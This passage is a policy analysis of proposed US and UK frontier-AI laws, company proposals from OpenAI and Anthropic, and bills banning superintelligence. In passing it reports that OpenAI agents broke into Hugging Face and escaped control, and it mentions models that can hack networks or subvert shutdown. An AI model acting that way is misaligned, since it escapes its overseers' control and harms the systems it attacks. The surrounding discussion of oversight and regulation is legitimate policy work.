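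The bill does not clearly oblige the company to carry out the recommendations. The company would have to describe what it had done or intended to do, and it could apparently say that it intended to do very little. The verifiers' main sanction is to refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend it. They would have 72 hours to do this after concluding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

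The developer would choose its own verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. But the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Victims of a disaster could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct, not carelessness, and only if the misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. They would need clear and convincing evidence.

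### Incident reports and emergency orders

Every frontier developer, whatever its size, would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. If people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports.

The 72 hours start when a company learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. OpenAI had warning signs in late May but did not announce its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in until 21 July. A prosecutor could argue that the 72 hours began in May, because the company already had the facts. OpenAI could answer that nobody had yet understood them. The bill doesn't define "loss of control" either, so officials and judges would have to settle both points.

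The emergency power would work in two stages. The Secretary of Commerce could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Normally the company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger was too close to allow it. A final order would need a written finding of fact. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

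Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March. The company could ask for a hearing until 11 March, and if it asked that day, the Secretary would have to decide by 10 April. The order would lapse by 15 April unless replaced by a final order, which could keep the model suspended until mid-July. Until a final order was issued, the company could challenge the provisional one in court only on constitutional grounds. It might therefore lose six weeks to a mistaken order before a judge could correct it, and its only hearing in that time would be before the department that issued the order.

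An order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by retraining the same system under a new name. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

To prevent a repeat of June, the sponsors would bar all federal officials, including the president, from using any other power to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit may be weaker than it looks, because it depends on the government's reason for acting. An administration that imposed export controls over a jailbreak could say it was worried about national security in general, not about an imminent catastrophe.

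The $1 million maximum for ordinary breaches applies to each day separately, so a company that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. Under California's law, the maximum for the same delay would be $1 million.

### What would happen to the state laws

The pre-emption clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The consumer protection and nuisance claims in California's suit against OpenAI rest on such general laws, so the bill would probably not block them. State attorneys general could also sue under the federal law, though the US Attorney General could take over by filing a case about the same violations.

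The bill sets no separate start date for pre-emption, so states would apparently have to stop enforcing their rules as soon as the president signed it. But developers would have a year to publish a framework and arrange their first audit, and the Under Secretary would have six months to set up a way to report incidents. In the meantime, frontier AI would be less regulated in California than it is now. Congress could fix this by delaying pre-emption until the federal duties begin.

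The FRONTIER Act also has no expiry date, so it would bar states from regulating these subjects until Congress passed another law, even if the federal rules became obsolete. The June draft would have required Congress to revisit pre-emption after three years or let the states act again.

### One rulebook or fifty

Supporters of pre-emption argue that a developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so it should follow one set of rules. Trahan said in July that the bill would give developers a "single, clear national standard", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Scott Peters, another Democratic sponsor, warned of a "fifty-state patchwork". A company that has to satisfy many regulators may spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on safety. A single careless state legislature could also, in effect, set policy for the whole country.

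At present, though, the patchwork consists of three state laws that are nearly the same. They differ mainly in their deadlines for incident reports and in Illinois's audit requirement, and neither difference forces a company to break one state's law to obey another's. A company can comply with all three by reporting every incident within 72 hours and hiring one auditor.

The worry about future laws is more serious. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and international rules and finds that they share the main methods of managing risk but differ in what they govern. In November 2026 Democrats took full control of the government in six more states, which makes further state laws more likely. Some of those laws may be badly drafted or conflict.

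Opponents of pre-emption reply that Congress should set minimum standards and let states go further. ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups told Senate leaders in September that Congress should not replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The record so far supports them, since states passed all of the country's frontier AI laws. If the federal rules prove too weak, a state is likely to notice and act sooner than Congress.

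A federal floor does not give companies the single rulebook they want, so lawmakers have to choose between a floor and pre-emption. Pre-emption is reasonable if the federal duties are at least as strong as the state ones and are already in force. The 2025 clause met neither condition. The FRONTIER Act mostly meets the first but not the second. Its permanence is also hard to defend in a field where a threshold can go out of date within two years. Combining the July bill's narrow pre-emption with the June draft's three-year limit would have met more of the objections than either did alone.

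### The argument about China

Trump gave the other main argument against federal regulation in May, when he put off signing his order. If American developers have to stop for tests and paperwork while Chinese developers continue, the United States could lose its lead in a technology that matters to its armed forces and economy. On this view, a safety law could reduce safety, because the most powerful models would come from a country whose developers American officials cannot inspect.

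How much a law would slow developers depends on what it requires. A company at the bottom of the large tier has spent at least $1 billion in three years, or about $333 million a year. If its compliance audit cost $5 million, that would be 1.5% of its annual spending, and it could keep training models during the audit. Reports and audits are therefore unlikely to decide a race with China, but an emergency order suspending a leading model for four months might, and so might a licensing system with a long queue. The China argument is a reason to limit the power to stop models, but a weak objection to the rest of the FRONTIER Act.

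Some of the bill's duties would protect the American lead. Large developers would have to explain how they secure their model weights. If a foreign intelligence service steals a company's model, the company loses its advantage, however quickly it trained the model. Carson made a similar point about the export controls, warning that America risked its lead when officials acted case by case without clear standards.

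The administration's chip policy also fits poorly with its argument. Advanced chips are probably the resource that Chinese developers lack most. Yet *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. A government worried mainly about China's progress would gain more by restricting chip exports than by sparing American companies an audit.

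### After the midterms

The FRONTIER Act did not move quickly even after the break-in. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and members then left Washington to campaign. In the November elections Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They take over in January 2027, when any bill that has not passed lapses and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

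Trahan began rewriting her bill within weeks. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would pre-empt only state laws less strict than the federal law. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go on without him. In July she had needed a Republican partner because Republicans controlled the House. One of her Democratic co-sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had said openly that the bill was imperfect but that Congress needed one that could pass and that the president would sign.

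On 19 November the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Maloy's support matters because she praised the bill for leaving Utah free to write its own safeguards, and some Republicans dislike pre-emption because they see it as federal interference in their states.

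By 4 December the three had turned the outline into a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues count the draft, Schiff's bill and Trahan's revised bill as the serious proposals on frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would displace stronger state laws. Schiff's bill goes furthest. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect write the administration's current practice into law.

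Other Democrats want much more. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get Congress's permission to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. Neither plan looks likely to pass the Senate, but both make an audit requirement seem moderate.

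The new majorities make hearings nearly certain and a House vote on a frontier AI bill fairly likely. Democrats still have to agree on who will write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had left open the possibility of a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction. A new cross-party caucus on AI safety already has more than two dozen House members.

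Enactment is much less certain. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need votes from at least four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects openings for bipartisan legislation, but no clear timetable under divided government.

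Pre-emption may decide whether the FRONTIER Act becomes law. The White House had wanted it since 2025, and it was a large part of what the bill offered companies in return for new duties. By removing it, Democrats have made the bill easier for their own side to support but given Trump less reason to sign. He would find it awkward to veto audits that his own officials are already demanding, but he could insist on pre-emption in return for signing a bill that contains them.

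## Laws proposed by the AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a federal law in June 2026, within days of Trump's order on voluntary reviews and of the draft that became the FRONTIER Act. Each law would regulate the company that proposed it. Both wanted Congress to require outside testing of the most capable models, but disagreed about whether the government should be able to stop a model that did badly.

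OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated 2 June, builds on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", meaning that states work out the rules first and Congress then adopts them nationwide. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) came out eight days later.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models and companies | The "most capable" models, with no threshold given | Models above 10^25 operations, if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research |
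| Risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; progress towards recursive self-improvement | Cyberattacks; biological weapons; loss of control; automated research that could worsen the other three |
| Who tests | A federal body before public release, and certified outside assessors periodically | The developer and at least one independent evaluator |
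| Who can block a release | Nobody | A government agency, possibly only by going to court |
| State laws | Congress should displace those covering the same risks | Congress should displace them only narrowly, and only if federal rules are at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures |
| Liability | No blanket protection for developers | Obeying the law gives no protection from lawsuits |

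### Who could act on a bad result

OpenAI would give the testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart in the Commerce Department. This departed from Trump's order, which had put the National Security Agency in charge (SiliconANGLE, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, 2026). CAISI would examine a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards, then recommend changes. The developer could release the model anyway, but would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

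Publicity would put some pressure on a company, because ignoring an official warning about biological weapons would alarm its customers and give a strong argument to anyone who later sued it. But in a provision-by-provision critique, Khan (2026), of the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the deadline makes the duty only as strong as CAISI's capacity. CAISI could easily fall behind on its present small budget.

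OpenAI recognised this problem and proposed that Congress fund CAISI first, then make testing compulsory once it had enough staff and expertise. This creates a different problem, because Congress can displace state laws in a day but building a testing body takes years. Khan warns of a gap in which the state laws have gone and the federal system does not yet work. OpenAI says pre-emption should come with the federal framework "in place", which could mean that Congress has passed it or that it is running. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap.

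Khan also objects that several duties depend on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI does not define. Such vague terms can delay a law for years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. There is also no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the measures with the companies. Khan suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

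Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and publish a review. An agency could then act if the developer had not produced the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if someone had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

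Anthropic offered these powers as options, along with several ways to limit them. One would require the agency to sue before imposing anything. Another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. The agency could then do nothing if its scientists thought a model could help someone build a biological weapon but neither the developer nor its evaluator agreed. This would make the agency rely heavily on the evaluator, which the developer normally chooses. Anthropic admits that companies may look for a lenient one, and suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign the best of them at random in high-stakes cases.

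In an essay published with the framework, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared this system to the Federal Aviation Administration. But an aircraft needs approval before it carries passengers, and most of the framework's penalties would apply after a release. The government would therefore often act too late to prevent the first release. OpenAI proposed that the government test models before release, but without the power to act on the results.

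Neither proposal would clearly have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, which happened a month later. OpenAI wanted companies to report incidents "involving deployed models", but the prototype behind the break-in had not been deployed. Anthropic took its definition of an incident almost unchanged from California's law, which had the same gap.

### How Amodei's position moved

A year earlier Amodei had asked for much less. In June 2025 he opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation and wanted a federal standard requiring developers to disclose how they test their models and reduce the risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. In January 2026 he still thought transparency laws were the right place to start, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

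He explained the change in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June 2026 essay. He wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Meanwhile, disclosure would produce the evidence for better rules. Claude Mythos Preview convinced him that this evidence had arrived. He now wanted the law to require testing by qualified outsiders and to let the government block or reverse a release. These proposals went well beyond Trump's order.

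This account is reasonable, though it makes Anthropic's earlier lobbying look overcautious. In 2024, SB 1047 lost its planned regulator after the company asked for changes. Two years later, Amodei asked for an agency that could step in before a disaster. The evidence had changed a good deal by then, but legislators who take a company's advice on how much regulation is enough should still expect that advice to become outdated quickly, as Amodei's June proposal did after about three months.

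On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that the whole industry had to slow down because AI was speeding up the development of new AI and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group with greater abilities could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but that an extra year or two would now be useful.

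Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators permanent access, that developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments also seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He said companies would need government support for some forms of cooperation for legal reasons, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. He wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while negotiating, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

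*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes them as follows:

1. Companies must assess the risks of training a frontier model and using it internally, as well as of selling it.
2. Government agencies or authorised outsiders test models, and can block any that pose an unacceptable risk.
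3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
4. A new model has to wait 60 to 90 days before it can help develop its successor.
5. Regulators can block the training or deployment of models above set levels of ability unless their safeguards are good enough.

The first and last of these cover training and internal use, where the June framework was weakest. In passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company that had failed to take reasonable care.

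The waiting period is the newest idea. If each model helps build a better one even faster, development could become too fast for people to supervise. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and would let a qualified agency extend it. Even if an AI could build its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would limit development to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six.

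However, the wait would not limit how much better each generation could be, and older models could continue the research in the meantime. It would therefore do more to prevent a runaway process than to slow ordinary progress. A regulator would also have to decide which models were new enough to trigger the wait. Otherwise, a company could avoid it by splitting one large advance into many small updates. The regulator would need to measure the models' abilities, since training compute is no longer a reliable guide.

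### What the companies have done without a law

Anthropic announced several voluntary steps alongside these essays. The best documented is its promise to let in outside evaluators. By 15 October six METR employees had company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

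That was better than the terms Anthropic first sought. CNA adds that both Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators still have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report, needs the company's permission to publish. Mowshowitz welcomes what the developers have done but thinks they have fallen short of the employee-like access they promised.

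An earlier METR report on Anthropic's accelerating development, separate from the new arrangement, shows why redactions matter. Anthropic removed a lot from it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, ETV Bharat reported. He may well be right, but the redactions still leave the public having to trust METR on a question that could decide how strict the law should be.

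On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the models' alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work after moving dozens earlier, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

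Outsiders can't easily check most of this. Only Anthropic knows how firm its November date was, and a count of security issues means little to outsiders unless they know how serious the issues were. The delay still puts the company at a disadvantage if Amodei is right that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic also adopted its own waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving later models. Safety research is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* points out that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants Congress to impose, and would in theory allow 26 generations a year. Amodei called it an experiment that might grow longer. A company that waited 90 days alone would give its rivals three months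 to catch up. This is a fair argument for a law, but it also suggests that we should expect little from voluntary restraint.

### How rival companies responded

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the September essay on the day it appeared and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote that Amodei was "right" and reposted his own warning from 2023, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Neither man endorsed the whole plan, and Musk proposed no policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

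Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, does not appear to have answered publicly. Constantin reports that the company kept up its pace, releasing four Gemini 4 models that autumn, and on 29 November credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains. But Google did sign a White House agreement on independent evaluations, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

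Hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman gave a fuller answer in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written with the company's president, Greg Brockman. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)).

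The proposed limits would be defined partly by perplexity, another way of expressing the pretraining loss that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested. Pachocki concedes that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures over time, but it calculates them on internal code, so nobody else can verify them.

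According to Diario TI, the two November essays differ mainly in who decides. Amodei wants the limits in law, while Altman and Brockman rely on standards agreed between companies and give governments no specific role. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Their approach fits poorly with OpenAI's June blueprint, which said that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes.

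### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape regulation to serve themselves at the public's expense. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, alleged regulatory capture on the day Amodei's November essay appeared. He argued that when rules are made for laboratories that can afford many lawyers, the established companies get to write them and shut out everyone else. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complained that Amodei spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it.

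Good evidence for this charge would include duties that burden small rivals more than the companies proposing them, and documents showing that a company lobbied privately against rules it supported in public.

Anthropic's framework handles cost fairly well. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $300 million in research spending would be exempt, however powerful its model. If complying cost a covered company $30 million a year, that would be 3% of the budget of a company spending $1 billion on research and 0.15% for one spending $20 billion. This favours the largest companies, but a rival that can raise $1 billion a year is unlikely to stop competing because of a 3% cost.

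OpenAI also says it wants to protect start-ups, but it names no threshold, so nobody can tell whether its proposal would do so. Khan calls OpenAI's proposed audits and tests a "tollbooth" that a growing company would reach just as it tried to join the frontier. OpenAI would also stop federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised evaluation. If CAISI had a long queue, a new company could release its model when the deadline passed but still be unable to sell it to the government.

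Other parts of OpenAI's blueprint also fit the charge. The company would not have to follow state laws on frontier AI, would help develop the tests, and could ignore the results as long as it published them. But OpenAI accepted annual audits and did not ask for immunity from lawsuits, which would have benefited it greatly.

Several of Anthropic's proposals could work against its commercial interests. It wants fines that rise with worldwide revenue. Its summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for "surgical" pre-emption of state laws, although broader pre-emption would save the company money. Its proposed compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so the framework could cover Claude models that California's law misses. The proposed waiting period would bind whichever company had the most advanced model, which has often been Anthropic, and give the others time to catch up.

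The fifth of Amodei's November principles is more convenient for his company. If regulators blocked training until a developer's safeguards were good enough, a company with a large safety staff would be allowed to start training sooner. Amodei also said in June that Anthropic would spend substantial money to support its proposals. Neither fact proves a selfish motive, since a company that sincerely feared a disaster would also hire safety researchers and pay for lobbying.

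The other version of the charge is that Anthropic wanted publicity before it sold shares. It had confidentially filed a draft prospectus by the time of the September essay, and its shares began trading in November. The timing fits, but Amodei had been asking for regulation since long before then, and he made his most demanding proposal after the sale. He also told new shareholders that the next product would be late, which is an odd way to promote a company. The Straits Times reported that the shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, but one morning's price isn't evidence of his reasons.

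The published texts give some support to the charge of regulatory capture against OpenAI's June blueprint, but little against Anthropic's proposals. Capture could still happen later, when officials write the detailed rules. Khan warns that an agency that keeps revising its standards stays open to influence from the most technically capable company it deals with. Frontier AI laws need regular updating, so this risk is hard to avoid. Governments could reduce it by consulting the public, publishing reasons for each change, and employing officials with enough expertise to write policy without a company's draft.

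### The complaint that the proposals are too weak

Many critics think the companies have asked for too little. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, responded to Amodei's November essay by writing that blog posts were nice but laws were better, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. The AI Daily Brief reports the objection that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the companies could stop themselves.

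The employees' answer is reasonable, because a company that stops alone mostly helps its competitors. But it is less convincing as a defence of half measures when a company could do more without falling behind. Anthropic could probably wait longer than 14 days, since it has just accepted a six-week delay.

Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that they would constrain developers much. The leading developers already test their models, so a duty to test changes little unless someone has the power to fail a model. He also suspects that a company such as Meta or xAI could formally comply with any requirement to report risks while ignoring its purpose. Amodei proposes a power to block models, which is meant to address these problems, but he has not yet specified how much risk would be unacceptable or who would decide.

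Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree more deeply about whether slowing down is enough. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain why he believes companies can build AI safely or how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country and company took part.

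## Superintelligence bans and the Finnish-led declaration

Some legislators want to go further than the pause in AI development that Amodei rejects, and make it a crime to build superintelligence. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to do this on 8 September 2026, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled an American one on 23 September. Neither is likely to become law soon, but the sponsors also use them to press governments and election candidates. That month, Finland and Norway persuaded about 20 countries to sign a declaration in which they asked for much less.

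### The Sobel bill

A private member's bill is one introduced by an MP who is not a minister. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law, as Stan explains in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Bills of this kind wait behind those whose sponsors won a ballot for debating time. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill with a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

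ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by its possible effects. An AI system qualifies if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A court would therefore not have to decide what intelligence is or how to compare a machine's with a person's.

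The draft also controls three kinds of precursor:

- **Resources.** These include computing power for AI. Suppliers that the Home Secretary designates would have to keep a register of their customers and report how they share out their capacity.
- **Skills.** These are hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology, all with little human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them, such as filtering training data.
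- **Accelerants.** These are research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The draft names one, automated AI research, and makes it a crime to pursue it.

An individual who broke the main ban could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally have to order the model destroyed. The Home Secretary could also order a developer to stop work for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule. The bans would bind the state too, so British intelligence agencies could not build such a system.

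*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government said the bill was not the "right approach", although it was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham in support of the bill, including 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. In late 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed a ControlAI statement that asked only for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*. More parliamentarians probably support some kind of law than support a ban.

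The bill's second reading, when MPs first debate the principle of a bill, was due on Friday 13 November. MPs do not appear to have debated it, since *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate six days later as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber. On these Fridays MPs usually reach only the first few bills on the list, and a single objection can block any they have not reached. Missing a debate is therefore weak evidence of what MPs think of a bill, and the government's refusal to support this one matters much more.

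### The Sanders and Casar bill

The American bill would also require developers to pause work on advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules and set up a way to review models. Its sponsors call it both the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act.

| | Sobel bill | Sanders and Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security by defeating human authorities | AI that outperforms people in most fields, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
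| Other main restrictions | Controls on precursors, including a ban on automated AI research | A pause on advanced AI, then federal approval before deployment |
| Longest prison term | Life | 20 years |
| Company penalty | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or £18 million if greater | The "corporate death penalty", presumably meaning dissolution |
| Work abroad | No offence if it takes place wholly outside Britain | The government would seek agreements and use export controls |

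*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The pause would be much easier to obey than the ban because a developer can estimate its training compute in advance.

Sanders and Casar changed their bill's definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as a system that could match human performance "across a broad range of domains" or could be easily modified to do so. Some models already on sale arguably meet that test. By 23 September, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The new wording is narrower, but a court would still have to decide which domains count.

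The Senate and House versions of the bill are both in committee and will lapse in January. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current course.

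### Three hard cases

Sobel's definition covers systems that obey a person as well as those that act on their own. A model that always followed instructions would legally count as superintelligent if it was good enough at hacking to disable the armed forces' networks, even if it was useless at everything else. Under the American bill, skill in one field would not be enough unless the model could disempower humanity.

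Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which took over only an undefended network in AISI's tests, fell well short of Sobel's definition. But Anthropic might still have committed an offence under the draft if it had trained the model in Britain. The draft counts work "designed to produce a material improvement" in a precursor skill, such as hacking, as helping to develop superintelligence. It has no exception for defenders, who need much of the same ability.

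The definition in Sobel's bill depends on what a system can do, so good behaviour would not help the developer of a model that could escape control but has never tried. The draft also leans against the defence that a model in a sealed facility can't damage anything. In deciding whether a developer had been reckless, a court would disregard extra precautions meant to manage a superintelligence rather than to avoid building one. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July makes this rule easy to understand.

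The American sponsors' documents differ on this case. The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says the bill would ban systems with dangerous abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands". But the sponsors' summary leaves that ability out of the definition and has the new agency supervise its removal. It is therefore unclear whether a developer whose model could resist being switched off would have to repair the model or destroy it.

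The hardest case is a model whose abilities the developer discovers only after training. The developer did not intend to build a superintelligence, so under Sobel's bill a prosecutor would have to prove recklessness: that there was a substantial risk, and that a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would have considered it properly or stopped. The draft presumes a substantial risk if the work materially improved a precursor skill, so the prosecutor could use the finished model as evidence that the risk existed beforehand. A careful developer could still be acquitted on the second point.

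Once the developer knew, it would have to switch the model off. Intentionally operating a superintelligence would be a separate offence, with no exception for safety research. The draft would require ministers to create a self-reporting scheme so that fear of prosecution did not stop people from admitting accidents. The scheme would protect only those who had taken the prescribed precautions. An employee could escape conviction by proving that they had not intended to take part, could not reasonably have known, and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it.

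### Whether a developer could know in advance

A developer usually could not know before training whether a model would meet either bill's definition of superintelligence. In the critique of OpenAI's June blueprint, Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even hacking and weapons-related abilities. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, according to Common Dreams. They were criticising Amodei's plan to approve models case by case, but the same problem affects a ban based on a model's abilities.

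A developer would know, however, whether it was automating its research or training a model to hack. Sobel's bill would therefore rely mainly on its precursor rules. Criminal law often restricts precursors to harm, for instance by banning the possession of explosives. But general models tend to improve at hacking as they improve at programming, so the presumption about risk could apply to almost every new frontier model. The bill, which its sponsors describe as narrow, would then restrict most frontier development in Britain.

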